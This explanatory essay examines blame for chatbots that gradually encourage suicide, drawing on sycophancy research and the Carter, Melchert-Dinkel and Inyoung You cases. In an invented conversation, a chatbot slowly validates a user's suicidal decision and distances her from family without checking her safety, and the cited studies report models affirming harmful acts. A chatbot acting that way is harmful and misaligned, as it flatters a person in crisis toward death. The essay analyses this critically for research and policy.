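# Culpability for cumulative encouragement in long chatbot conversations

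## What is cumulative encouragement, and why can judging one message at a time miss it?

Cumulative encouragement is support for a harmful act, such as suicide or an attack on other people, that builds up over many replies in a conversation, whether or not any one of those replies would be serious alone. People did this to each other long before computers, but it has become a pressing concern because general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now hold long private conversations with people in distress. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) call these products the default therapist for many people in crisis and note that families and survivors have alleged that chatbots contributed to suicides.

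Culpability is the degree to which someone deserves blame, given what they did, what they knew or intended, and what excuses they have. The concept originally applied to people, who choose their words and can answer for them. Whether it also applies to a program, or only to the people who build and run one, is a separate question. Blaming either one requires first deciding what the wrong is, which is hard to do with cumulative encouragement.

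### Turns, context and memory

A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. The language model does not retain the conversation between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole exchange so far plus the new message, and the model generates its reply from all of that text. Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. If the model gives a warm or approving reply at turn 5, it generates its reply at turn 6 partly from that text.

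A model's context window is the text it can draw on at once. In Anthropic's current large models, it holds up to a million tokens (fragments of words), the length of several long novels. Very long conversations can still exceed it, and the software may then summarise the early part or drop the oldest messages. Recall also gets worse as the window fills, even before anything is dropped. A crisis disclosure, meaning a user's statement that they are thinking of or planning suicide, self-harm or violence, may therefore stay in the model's input word for word for an evening but remain only as a line in a summary some weeks later.

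Memory is a different mechanism that carries information from one conversation into the next. In ChatGPT, it started in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it has since become a background process that draws on many past chats to build and update a picture of the user. People can turn memory off, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. With memory on, a chat that looks new may draw on months of earlier conversations.

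### Sycophancy and sycophantic drift

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In everyday English, a sycophant flatters people to gain something, but researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assumes no motive, since most experiments cannot observe one. Calling a reply sycophantic therefore leaves the question of intent open.

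Chatbots have a strong tendency to affirm users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also affirmed an average of 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, including self-harm. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the exact figures will have changed.

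Sycophantic drift is growth in sycophancy as a conversation gets longer. Ye and colleagues describe one form of it, in which a model softens a correct assessment a little at each turn while the user keeps pressing, and no single reply amounts to a clear reversal. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar shift. Simulated users pushed one side of an issue for five turns, and in 44.0% of those conversations the model came to share a user's verdict that it had not shared at the start. Drift was lower when the simulated users argued their case (36.3%) than when they asked direct questions (51.0%), even though arguing produced more sycophancy overall. When users argued, the models had conceded at the first turn and had little room left to drift. Low drift can therefore mean either that a model held firm or that it gave in immediately.

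Most of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed blame training on human approval for sycophancy in general. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) found that agreement rose most when a model had a stored profile of the user.

### From informing to coercing

Encouragement is narrower than sycophancy because it concerns an act that someone might carry out, whereas sycophancy covers agreement about anything. A five-step scale helps distinguish how involved a speaker is in that act. The examples are all things one might say to a person who is thinking of suicide.

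| Step | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives facts without favouring the act | "Thoughts like these are common in depression, and they often pass." |
| Validating | Accepts a feeling as real and understandable | "After a year like that, of course you are exhausted." |
| Encouraging | Speaks in favour of the act | "Going through with it would be the right decision." |
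| Assisting | Helps to prepare the act or carry it out | "I can write the goodbye letter for you." |
| Coercing | Overbears the person's will with threats or pressure | "Back out now and you will never hear from me again." |

These categories overlap. Giving facts becomes assistance when a person needs those facts in order to act. For slow encouragement, the boundary to watch is between validating and encouraging, because we want chatbots to validate people. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that skilled clinicians validate a patient's pain and also gently challenge distorted thinking, such as the belief that one is a burden. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models behave under sustained pressure from a user, scores these two skills separately. In its running example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline. A model can acknowledge the anger without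 agreeing that the colleague did it on purpose, for which there is no evidence. The eight models tested tended to fail by either giving way to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, responding coldly.

Even specialists find subtle sycophancy hard to judge. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Open flattery and similar behaviour aimed at the user as a person averaged 1.15. Subtler versions, such as a deferential tone or leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Cumulative encouragement can consist largely of these subtler behaviours.

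### What culpability consists of

Lawyers usually divide culpability into conduct, mental state, causation and excuse. Conduct is what a person did, including anything they said, or what they failed to do when they had a duty to act.

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, ranks four levels of culpable mental state. Imagine a man who tells a despairing friend that she would be better off dead. He acts with purpose if he wants her to die. He acts with knowledge if he has no wish either way but is practically certain that she will act on what he says. He is reckless if he knows there is a serious risk that she will and says it anyway, perhaps to win an argument. He is negligent if he doesn't notice the danger but a reasonable person would have. States differ on the details. Massachusetts, for example, uses the standard of "wanton or reckless" conduct, which can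 also cover someone who missed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened when it did. Many things meet this test (the friend's phone may be a but-for cause too), so the law also requires a legal cause, which is a but-for cause considered close enough to the harm to carry responsibility. The usual obstacle in cases of encouragement is an intervening choice, which is a later free decision by another person that may cut off the responsibility of whoever influenced it. Excuses such as youth, mental illness, duress and honest mistake can then reduce or remove blame for someone who did cause harm.

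How much of this anyone has to prove depends on whether the question is criminal guilt, civil liability or moral blame. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, normally of a blameworthy mental state as well as an act, and can lead to prison. In a civil case, the injured person or their family sues for compensation and has to show that their account is more likely true than not. Proving carelessness is often enough, and some rules on defective products don't require even that. Moral blame doesn't depend on a court's decision. A person can deserve a great deal of it for something legal, and a company can owe damages even when nobody in it deserves much blame.

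### An invented conversation

Nora, a hypothetical user, has lost her job and is staying with her sister. Late one night, she starts writing to a chatbot. She talks about "ending it" but never goes into detail.

| Turn | What passes between them | Innocent reading of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora has barely slept since she lost her job. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and that anyone would feel worn down. | Ordinary sympathy |
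| 2 | Her sister keeps telling her to cheer up. The chatbot replies that her sister may mean well but does not seem to be hearing her. | Taking a complaint about family seriously |
| 3 | She sometimes thinks about ending it, since nobody would miss her. The chatbot thanks her for her honesty and tells her she can say anything here without judgment. | Keeping a frightened person talking |
| 4 | She wonders whether to tell her sister. The chatbot replies that this is up to her, and that she owes no explanation to people who would only panic. | Respect for her privacy |
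| 5 | Thinking about ending it is the one thing that calms her. The chatbot replies that, after so much pain, it makes sense for a way out to feel like relief. | Naming a feeling accurately |
| 6 | She asks if she is being selfish. The chatbot replies that she is not, and that she has thought about this more carefully than people give her credit for. | Lifting shame from someone who is hard on herself |
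| 7 | A friend has invited her over for the weekend and she does not want to go. The chatbot replies that she need not go and put on a face for anyone, and that here she never has to pretend. | Support for turning down a visit she cannot face |
| 8 | She has more or less decided, and feels at peace. The chatbot replies that it is glad she has found some peace and trusts her to know what is right for her. | Respect for an adult's decision, say to leave a job or a marriage |

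Each reading in the right-hand column is fair on its own, and some describe good practice, but each relies on something the rest of the conversation was supposed to provide. Keeping Nora talking is a good reason for a gentle answer at turn 3 if the chatbot then asks whether she is safe or mentions someone who could help, but it does neither in the next five turns. The reply at turn 5 does the first half of what a clinician would do, but the chatbot never follows it with the challenge that should come next. Privacy from an anxious sister does little harm while Nora has other people to talk to, but at turn 7 the chatbot helps her put off one of them. Anyone who has read turn 3 can tell that she is not talking about a job at turn 8.

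A charitable reader can excuse any one reply by assuming that the others were better, but can't assume that about all eight at once. Over the eight replies, the chatbot approves of a feeling, then a secret, then the thought of dying, and finally a decision, while the number of people around Nora shrinks. Because every step goes the same way, the pattern can't be an accident of tone.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "No step goes the other way.")*

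The same thing happens between people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform, grouped chat messages into 50-line conversations because a line can be harmless in one setting and part of grooming in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a user's request can look ordinary until it is read alongside earlier signs of distress or hostile intent. This applies to threats against others as well as suicide, and to the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. The practical response is conversation-level monitoring, which assesses the whole exchange, or several exchanges with one user, instead of each reply by itself.

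### Is the whole worse than its parts?

Judging one message at a time can mean reviewing a reply with everything else hidden, which fails badly in Nora's case. It can also mean reviewing a reply in light of everything before it. This works much better, since turn 8 is alarming to anyone who has read turns 1 to 7. A sceptic could then deny that the sequence involves any wrong beyond those in its individual replies, and say that a few replies were bad but looked acceptable only because the reviewer couldn't see the context.

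This objection is serious, but it doesn't deal well with the middle of the conversation. Turn 4 is a small step from turn 3, and turn 5 from turn 4, so a reviewer who only asks whether each reply goes much further than the last may never find one to object to. The law uses the term "course of conduct" for a series of acts judged together as one wrong, and that idea would seem unnecessary if adding up single acts always worked.

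Repetition might also do harm that no single reply does. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that an isolated affectionate or sycophantic reply may be benign, while repeated or escalating ones may not be. They track behaviours such as a chatbot presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, or promising to agree whatever happens. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated reassurance can weaken independent judgment without any single event being clearly harmful, though they offer this as a mechanism to investigate.

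There is little direct evidence on whether encouragement has a cumulative effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a whole conversation from the effect of one feature of it, such as empathy, and from the effect of the dose of that feature. Comparing doses can mislead because other factors may change with the dose. For example, someone in deeper despair may write for longer and so receive more sympathetic replies, and the despair could be causing the harm. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't settle the question either. After an eight-turn chat about a real conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. In two other experiments, people who read just one sycophantic reply about an imagined conflict shifted by 43% and 62%. The set-ups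 differ too much to compare these effects, but the results show that a single reply can shift people's judgments.

The central question is what, if anything, makes the sequence worse than the sum of its replies. Repetition may cause more harm. The pattern may instead be only evidence of what the speaker must have known by turn 8. Or the eight replies may together make up one act, talking someone into dying, which none of them is alone.

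## Why was Michelle Carter convicted for one phone call and not for two weeks of messages?

Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in a parked truck in Fairhaven, Massachusetts, on July 12, 2014. For about two weeks she had pressed him by text message to go through with it, and she was on the phone with him, miles away, while he did. In June 2017 a juvenile court judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts means causing a death unintentionally through wanton or reckless conduct.

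The judge found that Carter's messages were reckless but did not cause Roy's death. In his view, the cause was Carter telling Roy on the phone that evening to get back in the truck, after he had broken off the attempt and got out. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), having allowed the prosecution to go ahead in a 2016 opinion.

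The two weeks of messages counted for a good deal in Carter's case, although the courts were not very clear about how. The case is therefore less discouraging than it first seems for anyone who thinks slow encouragement can be a serious wrong.

### From urging help to pressing him to die

Carter and Roy met in 2012, while both were visiting relatives in Florida. They rarely saw each other afterwards and carried on the relationship by text and phone. Roy was depressed and tried to end his life several times between October 2012 and July 2014. Each time he stopped or looked for rescue, which became important to the verdict.

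For a long time Carter argued against suicide. In early June 2014, when she was planning to go into hospital for an eating disorder, she asked Roy to come too, so that doctors could treat his depression and they could support each other. He refused. Binder and Chiesa (2018) write in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, a law review article on the case, that she changed her position only after he had persuaded her that nothing else would relieve his misery. If that is right, they influenced each other, with Roy talking Carter into his view of his own life and Carter then repeating it to him more forcefully than he had expressed it.

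By early July Carter was helping Roy plan his suicide. When he worried about his family, she told him that they would be sad for a while and then accept it, and she promised to look after them. When he put it off, she scolded him and got him to promise to do it. She also threatened to get him treatment, which she knew he did not want, if he didn't go ahead. In the last two days she told him four times that he just had to do it.

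Two days before Roy died, Carter told friends that he was missing, though she was in touch with him. Prosecutors called this a "dry run". They argued that she wanted her friends' attention and then needed him to die so that they wouldn't find out she had lied.

On the evening of July 12, Carter and Roy had two phone calls, each more than forty minutes long, which nobody recorded. Soon after the second call, Carter texted a friend that Roy had stopped answering, and later that she thought he had killed himself. More than two hours after the call, she texted Roy's sister to ask where he was, without mentioning what she knew.

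### Where the judge found a cause

Carter had waived her right to a jury, so the trial judge, Lawrence Moniz, decided the facts alone. He briefly explained his verdict from the bench, dividing the events roughly as follows.

| Stage | What happened | What the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 to July 12 | Carter presses Roy by text to carry out his plan | Reckless, but not proved to be a cause of his death |
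| Evening of July 12 | Roy begins the attempt, then gets out of the truck | Roy's own acts, including the act of saving himself |
| Moments later | Carter tells him to get back in, and he does | Reckless, and a cause of his death |
| After that | Carter calls nobody and does not tell him to get out | A reckless failure to help, and a cause of his death |

The judge put a lot of weight on how much Roy had done for himself. Roy had researched the method, collected what he needed, picked the place and started. Despite Carter's messages, the judge treated these as Roy's own decisions, which the previous section called intervening choices. Then Roy got out of the truck, just as he had abandoned earlier attempts, and broke what the judge called his "chain of self-causation". He was safe for the moment, so his death needed a new explanation, which the judge found in Carter's instruction.

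The judge said it made no difference that Roy might well have tried again the next day, as Carter's defenders could argue. Her instruction could still be a but-for cause of his death, because he lost the time he would otherwise have lived, even if it was only a day.

The last row of the table needs explaining because people in the United States usually have no legal duty to rescue each other. Judge Moniz relied on an exception from *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), in which two people started a warehouse fire and left without reporting it, and firefighters died. Under that exception, someone who creates a life-threatening risk has to take reasonable steps to reduce it. Carter had created such a risk by sending Roy back into the truck. She knew where he was and had his mother's and sister's phone numbers, and the police and fire departments were about half a mile from the truck. She could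 also have told him to get out again.

On appeal, Carter's lawyers argued that she had been charged over an act but convicted for failing to act. The Supreme Judicial Court answered that the charge covered both, and that the conviction rested on her order to Conrad Roy to get back in his truck as well as her failure to get help afterward.

Judge Moniz found that this duty began with Carter's order. One could argue that it began earlier, when she learned that Roy had started the attempt, because two weeks of reckless pressure had already put him in danger. On the judge's reasoning, a person who encourages someone for weeks and then listens in silence while he dies may not be guilty of any homicide. At the time of the trial, Massachusetts had no separate crime of encouraging or assisting suicide with which to charge such a person instead.

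### What the earlier messages still did

The judge used the messages first to establish what Carter knew. He said that when she told Roy to go back, she was aware of "his ambiguities, his fears, his concerns", because Roy had been describing them to her for weeks. A defence lawyer could otherwise have presented the order as a panicked remark by a teenager who didn't grasp what was happening. Given the texts, the Supreme Judicial Court thought recklessness was "not a close question".

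The messages also weakened the defense's argument about her age. Carter's lawyers wanted the court to ask what a reasonable juvenile, rather than a reasonable person, would have understood. The court avoided the issue by relying on what Carter herself understood. She was a month short of 18 and had spent days texting about the plan and demanding that Roy stop delaying, so her conduct on the night he died could hardly have been impulsive.

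Their other use is harder to define. In its 2016 opinion the court said that the relationship might have given Carter's words on the phone "more weight than mere words". This must be right as a description. If a passing stranger had told Roy to get back in the truck, he would probably have ignored it or been appalled. Carter's instruction had force because she was his girlfriend and closest confidant, had extracted a promise from him, and had answered each of his doubts.

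The trial judge held that the messages did not cause the death, but the appeal court then relied on them to explain why the phone call was so powerful. These positions are compatible, because earlier events can help explain why a cause had its effect without being causes themselves. Still, the distinction is thin, and the court did not spend much time on it.

Judge Moniz mostly used the sequence of messages as evidence of what Carter knew. The Supreme Judicial Court came closer to treating the messages as one act. It described a "systematic campaign of coercion" and used the phrase "course of conduct" in discussing free speech. But its explanation of causation focused on the moment at the truck.

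### Coercion, and the words nobody recorded

Carter's lawyers noticed that the trial judge never said she coerced Roy. This mattered because the 2016 opinion had allowed the case to proceed on the basis that the "coercive quality" of her words overwhelmed his will to live. If she only encouraged him, his return to the truck was his own free choice and the causal link was broken.

The Supreme Judicial Court replied that the judge's spoken remarks were not a full statement of his findings, and that his finding of causation at that precise moment included coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". The court also rejected Carter's description of her conduct as merely encouraging. It described Roy as ill, confused and weakened by the attempt, and said that Carter, the person he trusted most, badgered him back into the truck.

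That reading of the evidence is plausible, but it favours the verdict, because an appeal court in this position has to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether a judge could have convicted on it. It doesn't decide afresh whether Carter overpowered Roy. There is no evidence of any threat in the final call. On the scale in the previous section, the court moved Carter's words from "encouraging" to "coercing" largely because of her relationship with Roy and how long she had been encouraging him.

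The weakest part of the case is the evidence of what Carter said on the call. No witness heard her give the order, and there is no recording. The only source is a text message she sent to a friend, Samantha Boardman, on September 15, two months after the call. She wrote that Roy's death was her fault, that he had got out because he was scared, and that she had told him to get back in.

Massachusetts does not allow a conviction based solely on a confession made outside court, but the prosecution only needs some other evidence that the crime was real. In a homicide case, evidence that the victim is dead can be enough. The Supreme Judicial Court pointed to Roy's death, the earlier texts and the phone records, and Judge Moniz had compared photographs of the scene with Carter's description of what she had heard. This evidence shows that the two were talking while Roy was dying and that Carter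 wanted him to go through with it, but it doesn't show that he got out of his truck, or what she said if he did.

There are reasons to doubt the text. Carter wrote it in a long, guilty message that also blamed herself for failing Roy's mother and for not trying harder to help him, and grieving people sometimes claim more responsibility than they had. The prosecution's own account of the dry run also has her telling friends dramatic, untrue things about Roy. But the detail is specific and very damaging to her, and it fits the way Roy had backed out of earlier attempts. Judge Moniz was entitled to believe it. Still, the conclusion that one minute of the call caused Roy's death, and the weeks of messages did not, depends on a single sentence in that text, and without it Carter probably would not have been convicted.

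A chatbot provider would usually have the opposite problem, since the software stores the exact words of both sides.

### Old precedents for a new kind of case

Carter argued that nobody could have known that words alone might amount to manslaughter. The court cited older Massachusetts cases in response, but they support the conviction less firmly than its opinion suggests.

In *Commonwealth v. Bowen* (1816), a prisoner repeatedly urged the man in the next cell, Jewett, to kill himself. Jewett had been sentenced to death for murdering his father, and he killed himself a few hours before his public execution. Prosecutors charged Bowen with murder. The case shows that a Massachusetts court was willing to treat advice as a possible basis for homicide, but the jury acquitted him. According to the law report, this was probably because it doubted that his advice had caused the death. Binder and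 Chiesa add that suicide was then a crime, so the state could charge Bowen as an accomplice in Jewett's "self-murder" without proving that he had caused it. By 2014 suicide was no longer a crime, so prosecutors could not use that theory.

*Persampieri v. Commonwealth* (1961) is closer to Carter's case. A man told his wife he wanted a divorce, and she threatened to kill herself. He knew she had tried twice before. He taunted her for lacking the courage, handed her the means and, when she had difficulty, told her how to manage it. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and the court later held that a jury could have convicted him on those facts. His taunts resemble Carter's texts, but he was also in the room and physically helped her.

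In 2016 the Supreme Judicial Court admitted that it had never considered a manslaughter charge based on words alone. Binder and Chiesa searched for earlier American cases and found none in which a court convicted someone of homicide purely for encouraging another person who intentionally killed himself.

### When speech is part of a crime

The First Amendment protects a great deal of ugly speech, including speech in favour of suicide, but not "speech integral to criminal conduct", meaning words used to carry out a crime. The US Supreme Court established this exception in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union had picketed an ice distributor to force it into an agreement that would have broken Missouri's antitrust law. The Court held that the state could stop the picketing, even though picketing is a form of expression, because its only immediate purpose was to get the distributor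 to break the law.

The Supreme Judicial Court applied this to Carter. Manslaughter law covers any reckless conduct that kills, without mentioning speech, and the court saw no reason to exempt someone who used words. It said it was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death", not words alone.

The court also argued that the conviction would survive even strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Preserving life is a compelling interest, and in the court's view the restriction was narrow because it reached only pressure that overpowers a vulnerable person's will to live. The court expressly excluded general discussion of suicide or euthanasia, and conversations in which a doctor, relative or friend supports a mature adult with a terminal illness. It said these differ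 from such pressure in "kind and not degree".

That phrase is hard to apply to a conversation that changes gradually. Carter went from begging Roy to get treatment, to accepting his wish to die, to demanding that he act on it, and the kind of speech didn't obviously change at any single message. The court could avoid this problem because it could point to one clear order.

### Minnesota draws the line at assistance

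Five years before the second Carter opinion, Minnesota's highest court reached a result that looks like the opposite in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse. He looked for suicidal people on the internet and posed as a suicidal young female nurse. He gained their trust, recommended a method and pretended he would die too. Two of the people he wrote to killed themselves: Mark Drybrough, aged 32, in England in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, aged 19, in Canada in 2008.

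Minnesota had a statute against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, with a maximum of 15 years in prison. The trial court convicted Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging both victims. In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014, FindLaw), the Minnesota Supreme Court threw out those convictions and struck the words "advises" and "encourages" from the statute.

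The state had argued that his messages were speech integral to criminal conduct. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument because suicide is legal in Minnesota, England and Canada. The state could not rely on the crime of encouraging suicide either. That would be circular, since the speech would lose its protection merely because a statute had made it a crime. The incitement rule also did not apply, because it covers only speech that incites a lawless act.

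The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It read "assist" to mean providing someone with what they need in order to die, which can include instructions, and upheld that part of the ban because it required a direct causal link to the suicide. The ban on encouraging suicide required no such link. "Encourage" ordinarily means to give someone courage or hope, so the ban could reach people who merely express support for a right to die. Justice Page agreed with striking "encourage" and "advise" but thought "assist" should require something more concrete than speech. He warned that the state might otherwise prosecute the publisher of a book. The majority answered that the statute covered only speech directed at a particular individual.

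The case then went back to the trial court, which convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and of attempting to assist Kajouji's. The Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), upheld only the Drybrough conviction. Melchert-Dinkel had given Drybrough detailed instructions and steered him back to them when he wavered. The conviction stood even though Drybrough died four days after his last message and someone else had also sent him instructions, because the assistance did not have to be the only cause.

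Kajouji stuck to the method she had chosen, although Melchert-Dinkel kept recommending a different one, without detailed instructions. Prosecutors said that he had given her strength, a confidant and a partner in dying. The Court of Appeals held that all of this was comfort, advice and encouragement, which the state could no longer punish. Before that ruling, KROC News reported in *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide Case* that he had served almost six months in jail.

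Minnesota's courts have kept to this distinction. In *FEN v State* (2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation, for assisting a suicide. Binder and Chiesa note that the court distinguished instructions on how to die from emotional support for someone who has decided to die.

The two states' positions are closer than they seem. The Minnesota statute punished encouragement whether or not it had any effect, whereas the Massachusetts prosecutors had to prove that Carter caused a death. Massachusetts can also answer the charge of circular reasoning, because manslaughter exists independently of any rule about speech. But that answer depends on the proof of causation. Apart from her silence, everything Carter did to Roy was speech. If her words did not cause his death, there was no manslaughter for them to be integral to, and they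 would have been protected much as Melchert-Dinkel's encouragement was.

Neither state punishes encouragement by itself. Minnesota requires assistance, and Massachusetts required conduct that its court was willing to call coercion. Kajouji's case is more worrying here. Over several days, a correspondent who seemed to understand her completely offered her sympathy and companionship, and reassured her that dying would feel "nice". Those messages are about as close as the older cases come to the conversations that families now attribute to chatbots, and the sender's conviction for them did not stand.

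### Did the verdict split the difference?

Binder and Chiesa think that the Carter verdict is an unstable compromise between two views of what it means to cause a harm.

On one view, called utilitarian, the aim is to reduce harm, so people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their culpable acts, even when someone else's decision comes in between. It was easy to foresee that Roy might die if Carter kept urging him to kill himself. Since she apparently wanted him to die, this view could support a murder conviction with a life sentence.

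The other view, called libertarian, aims to protect freedom. It holds people responsible for their own acts, but not for what results from another person's free and voluntary act. On this view, Carter did not kill Roy, however badly she behaved, because he chose to die, and she should not have been convicted.

The actual outcome fits neither, because the judge held Carter fully responsible for causing the death, but for a crime of recklessness instead of intent. Manslaughter carries up to twenty years in Massachusetts, and she received fifteen months to serve, with another fifteen suspended. Binder and Chiesa blame American criminal law for treating causation as all or nothing. A civil court can often reduce damages to match the victim's share of responsibility, but a criminal court has to decide either that the defendant caused the death or that she didn't. If people feel that Roy and Carter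 were each partly responsible, the only way to reflect that is to pretend her state of mind was less culpable than it was.

This explains the charge and the sentence well. In 2016 the Supreme Judicial Court said there was evidence that Carter intended to pressure Roy into killing himself, but neither of its opinions explains why she was charged with an unintentional killing. Binder and Chiesa concede that her age may have been a factor, and prosecutors often choose the charge they are surest of proving.

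It works less well for the reasoning on causation. Binder and Chiesa say that the trial court adopted the foreseeability standard. If it had, the two weeks of messages should have counted as a cause, because Roy's death was as foreseeable on July 11 as on July 12. Judge Moniz instead took the liberty-protecting view and found that those messages did not cause the death, because Roy was still making his own decisions.

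The 2019 opinion, which came out after Binder and Chiesa's article, takes the same approach. The court said that Roy's choice to return to the truck was not free, because Carter had overpowered his will, rather than that it was free but foreseeable. Someone who cares about protecting liberty can accept this reasoning, since Binder and Chiesa say that speech loses its claim to respect when it is coercive or deceptive. The disagreement is then about whether Carter did overpower Roy's will.

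The court's position also has a problem, because it doesn't explain why Roy was acting freely when he drove to the car park and began his suicide attempt, if an hour later Carter's hold on him was strong enough to make his return to the truck involuntary. He was the same ill young man all day, under pressure that had been building for two weeks.

The best answer is that the call provided stronger evidence that Carter influenced what Roy did. Until Roy got out of his truck, his wishes and Carter's were aligned, so nobody could tell what he would have done without her, a point Binder and Chiesa make strongly. Her support may have strengthened his resolve, or his growing resolve may have worn down her resistance, and it is difficult to see how a court could rule out the second possibility beyond reasonable doubt. But after he got out to save himself, she told him to go back, and he did. This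 was the first evidence that came close to proving her words had changed what happened.

This makes the verdict more coherent than Binder and Chiesa allow, but it also exposes a gap. The state could convict Carter because Roy turned back when she was there to answer him. If her messages had removed his doubts so completely that he never got out of the truck, she would have had more influence over his death, but on Judge Moniz's reasoning she would not have been guilty of causing it. By turn 8, Nora, the invented user in the previous section, is like Roy in this hypothetical. She is calm and has more or less decided, so nobody needs to order her to do anything. Massachusetts prosecutors faced the question of accumulated pressure again when they charged Inyoung You after her boyfriend's suicide.

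## Where does the law already judge a pattern instead of a single act?

Alexander Urtula, a 22-year-old student at Boston College, killed himself on the morning of May 20, 2019, the day he was due to graduate. Prosecutors in Boston charged his girlfriend, Inyoung You, with involuntary manslaughter, the crime for which Michelle Carter had gone to jail. But they had no equivalent of Carter's phone call, because Inyoung You was begging Urtula to stop in the last hour of his life. Their case rested on the previous 18 months, so they had to treat a long series of cruel acts as one crime.

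A rule that judges a pattern of acts needs something to link them. The link can be the repetition itself, the effect on the victim, the relationship between the two people, or the intention behind the acts. The choice matters for chatbots, which can easily repeat themselves and affect people but may not intend anything.

### A manslaughter case without a final order

You and Urtula lived apart for much of their relationship and communicated mostly by text. According to the Suffolk County District Attorney's *Young Woman Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter for her Role in Boyfriend's Suicide* (2021), they exchanged 75,337 messages between March 29 and May 20, 2019. She sent 47,130 of them, or nearly 900 a day. Many were insults, and she repeatedly told him to kill himself. Boston 25 News reported that District Attorney Rachael Rollins, announcing the charge, said You had made her demands and threats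 knowing that she had "complete and total control" over Urtula. Urtula had written much the same thing, calling himself her slave and telling her that she controlled him completely.

Inyoung You's lawyers asked Judge Christine Roach to dismiss the charge, and described her ruling in a later court filing (Stern, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Defendant Inyoung You for Direct Appellate Review*). At that stage, Roach only had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for a trial. She accepted that prosecutors could establish legal cause by showing that You had overborne Urtula's will to live over time, even without "strict temporal proximity" between her words and his death.

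Roach dismissed the other half of the case, the claim that You had recklessly failed to get help. She hadn't called the emergency number, even though Urtula's brother told her to, and she had walked past a police officer on her way to Urtula. But she had also texted Urtula over a hundred times, sent his location to his brother and gone there herself. Roach thought prosecutors were using hindsight to find fault with a real attempt to save him.

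Her ruling on causation went further than the Carter verdict, which did not count the earlier messages as a cause. The facts partly explain the difference. Conrad Roy had tried to end his life several times before Carter started encouraging him. Prosecutors said that Urtula's medical records, journal and family all showed that he became suicidal only because of You's abuse, and a physician told the grand jury that Urtula would not have killed himself without it. If that is right, You's abuse was a but-for cause of his death, while Carter's messages before the phone call may not have been a but-for cause of Roy's. On this theory, the messages are judged together because of their combined effect on Urtula, and the relationship explains how they could have had that effect.

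You's lawyers objected that legal cause has to be close to the death in time and circumstances, because that closeness lets a court rule out other explanations, including the victim's own decision. Carter's order to get back in the truck left little room for other explanations, but eighteen months of behaviour left many possible, and Urtula, the one person who could have explained his decision, was dead. The lawyers asked whether every suicide after a miserable relationship would now be a possible manslaughter. They also argued that the theory gave people no fair warning, because emotional cruelty was not a crime in itself and it was unclear which insult made You's behaviour criminal.

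The causation argument is a good one. An expert's reconstruction of a dead man's state of mind may be enough for a trial to go ahead, but it is weak support for a finding beyond reasonable doubt. The argument about fair warning is weaker on these facts. Someone who repeatedly tells her boyfriend to kill himself could hardly be unaware that he might, even though nobody can identify which message made her conduct criminal. The argument would be stronger if she had never mentioned death, as the chatbot in Nora's invented conversation never quite does.

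No appeal court ruled on these questions. On December 23, 2021, You pleaded guilty and admitted that her abuse had contributed directly to Urtula's suicide. She gave up an appeal that was pending before the Supreme Judicial Court, according to Boston 25 News' *Woman charged in suicide death of Boston College student pleads guilty*. The judge sentenced her to two and a half years, suspended for ten years of probation, which meant she would go to jail only if she broke the conditions. A guilty plea sets no rule for other cases, so Roach's reading of Carter remains one trial judge's view, reached under a low standard of proof.

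### Crimes that consist of a pattern

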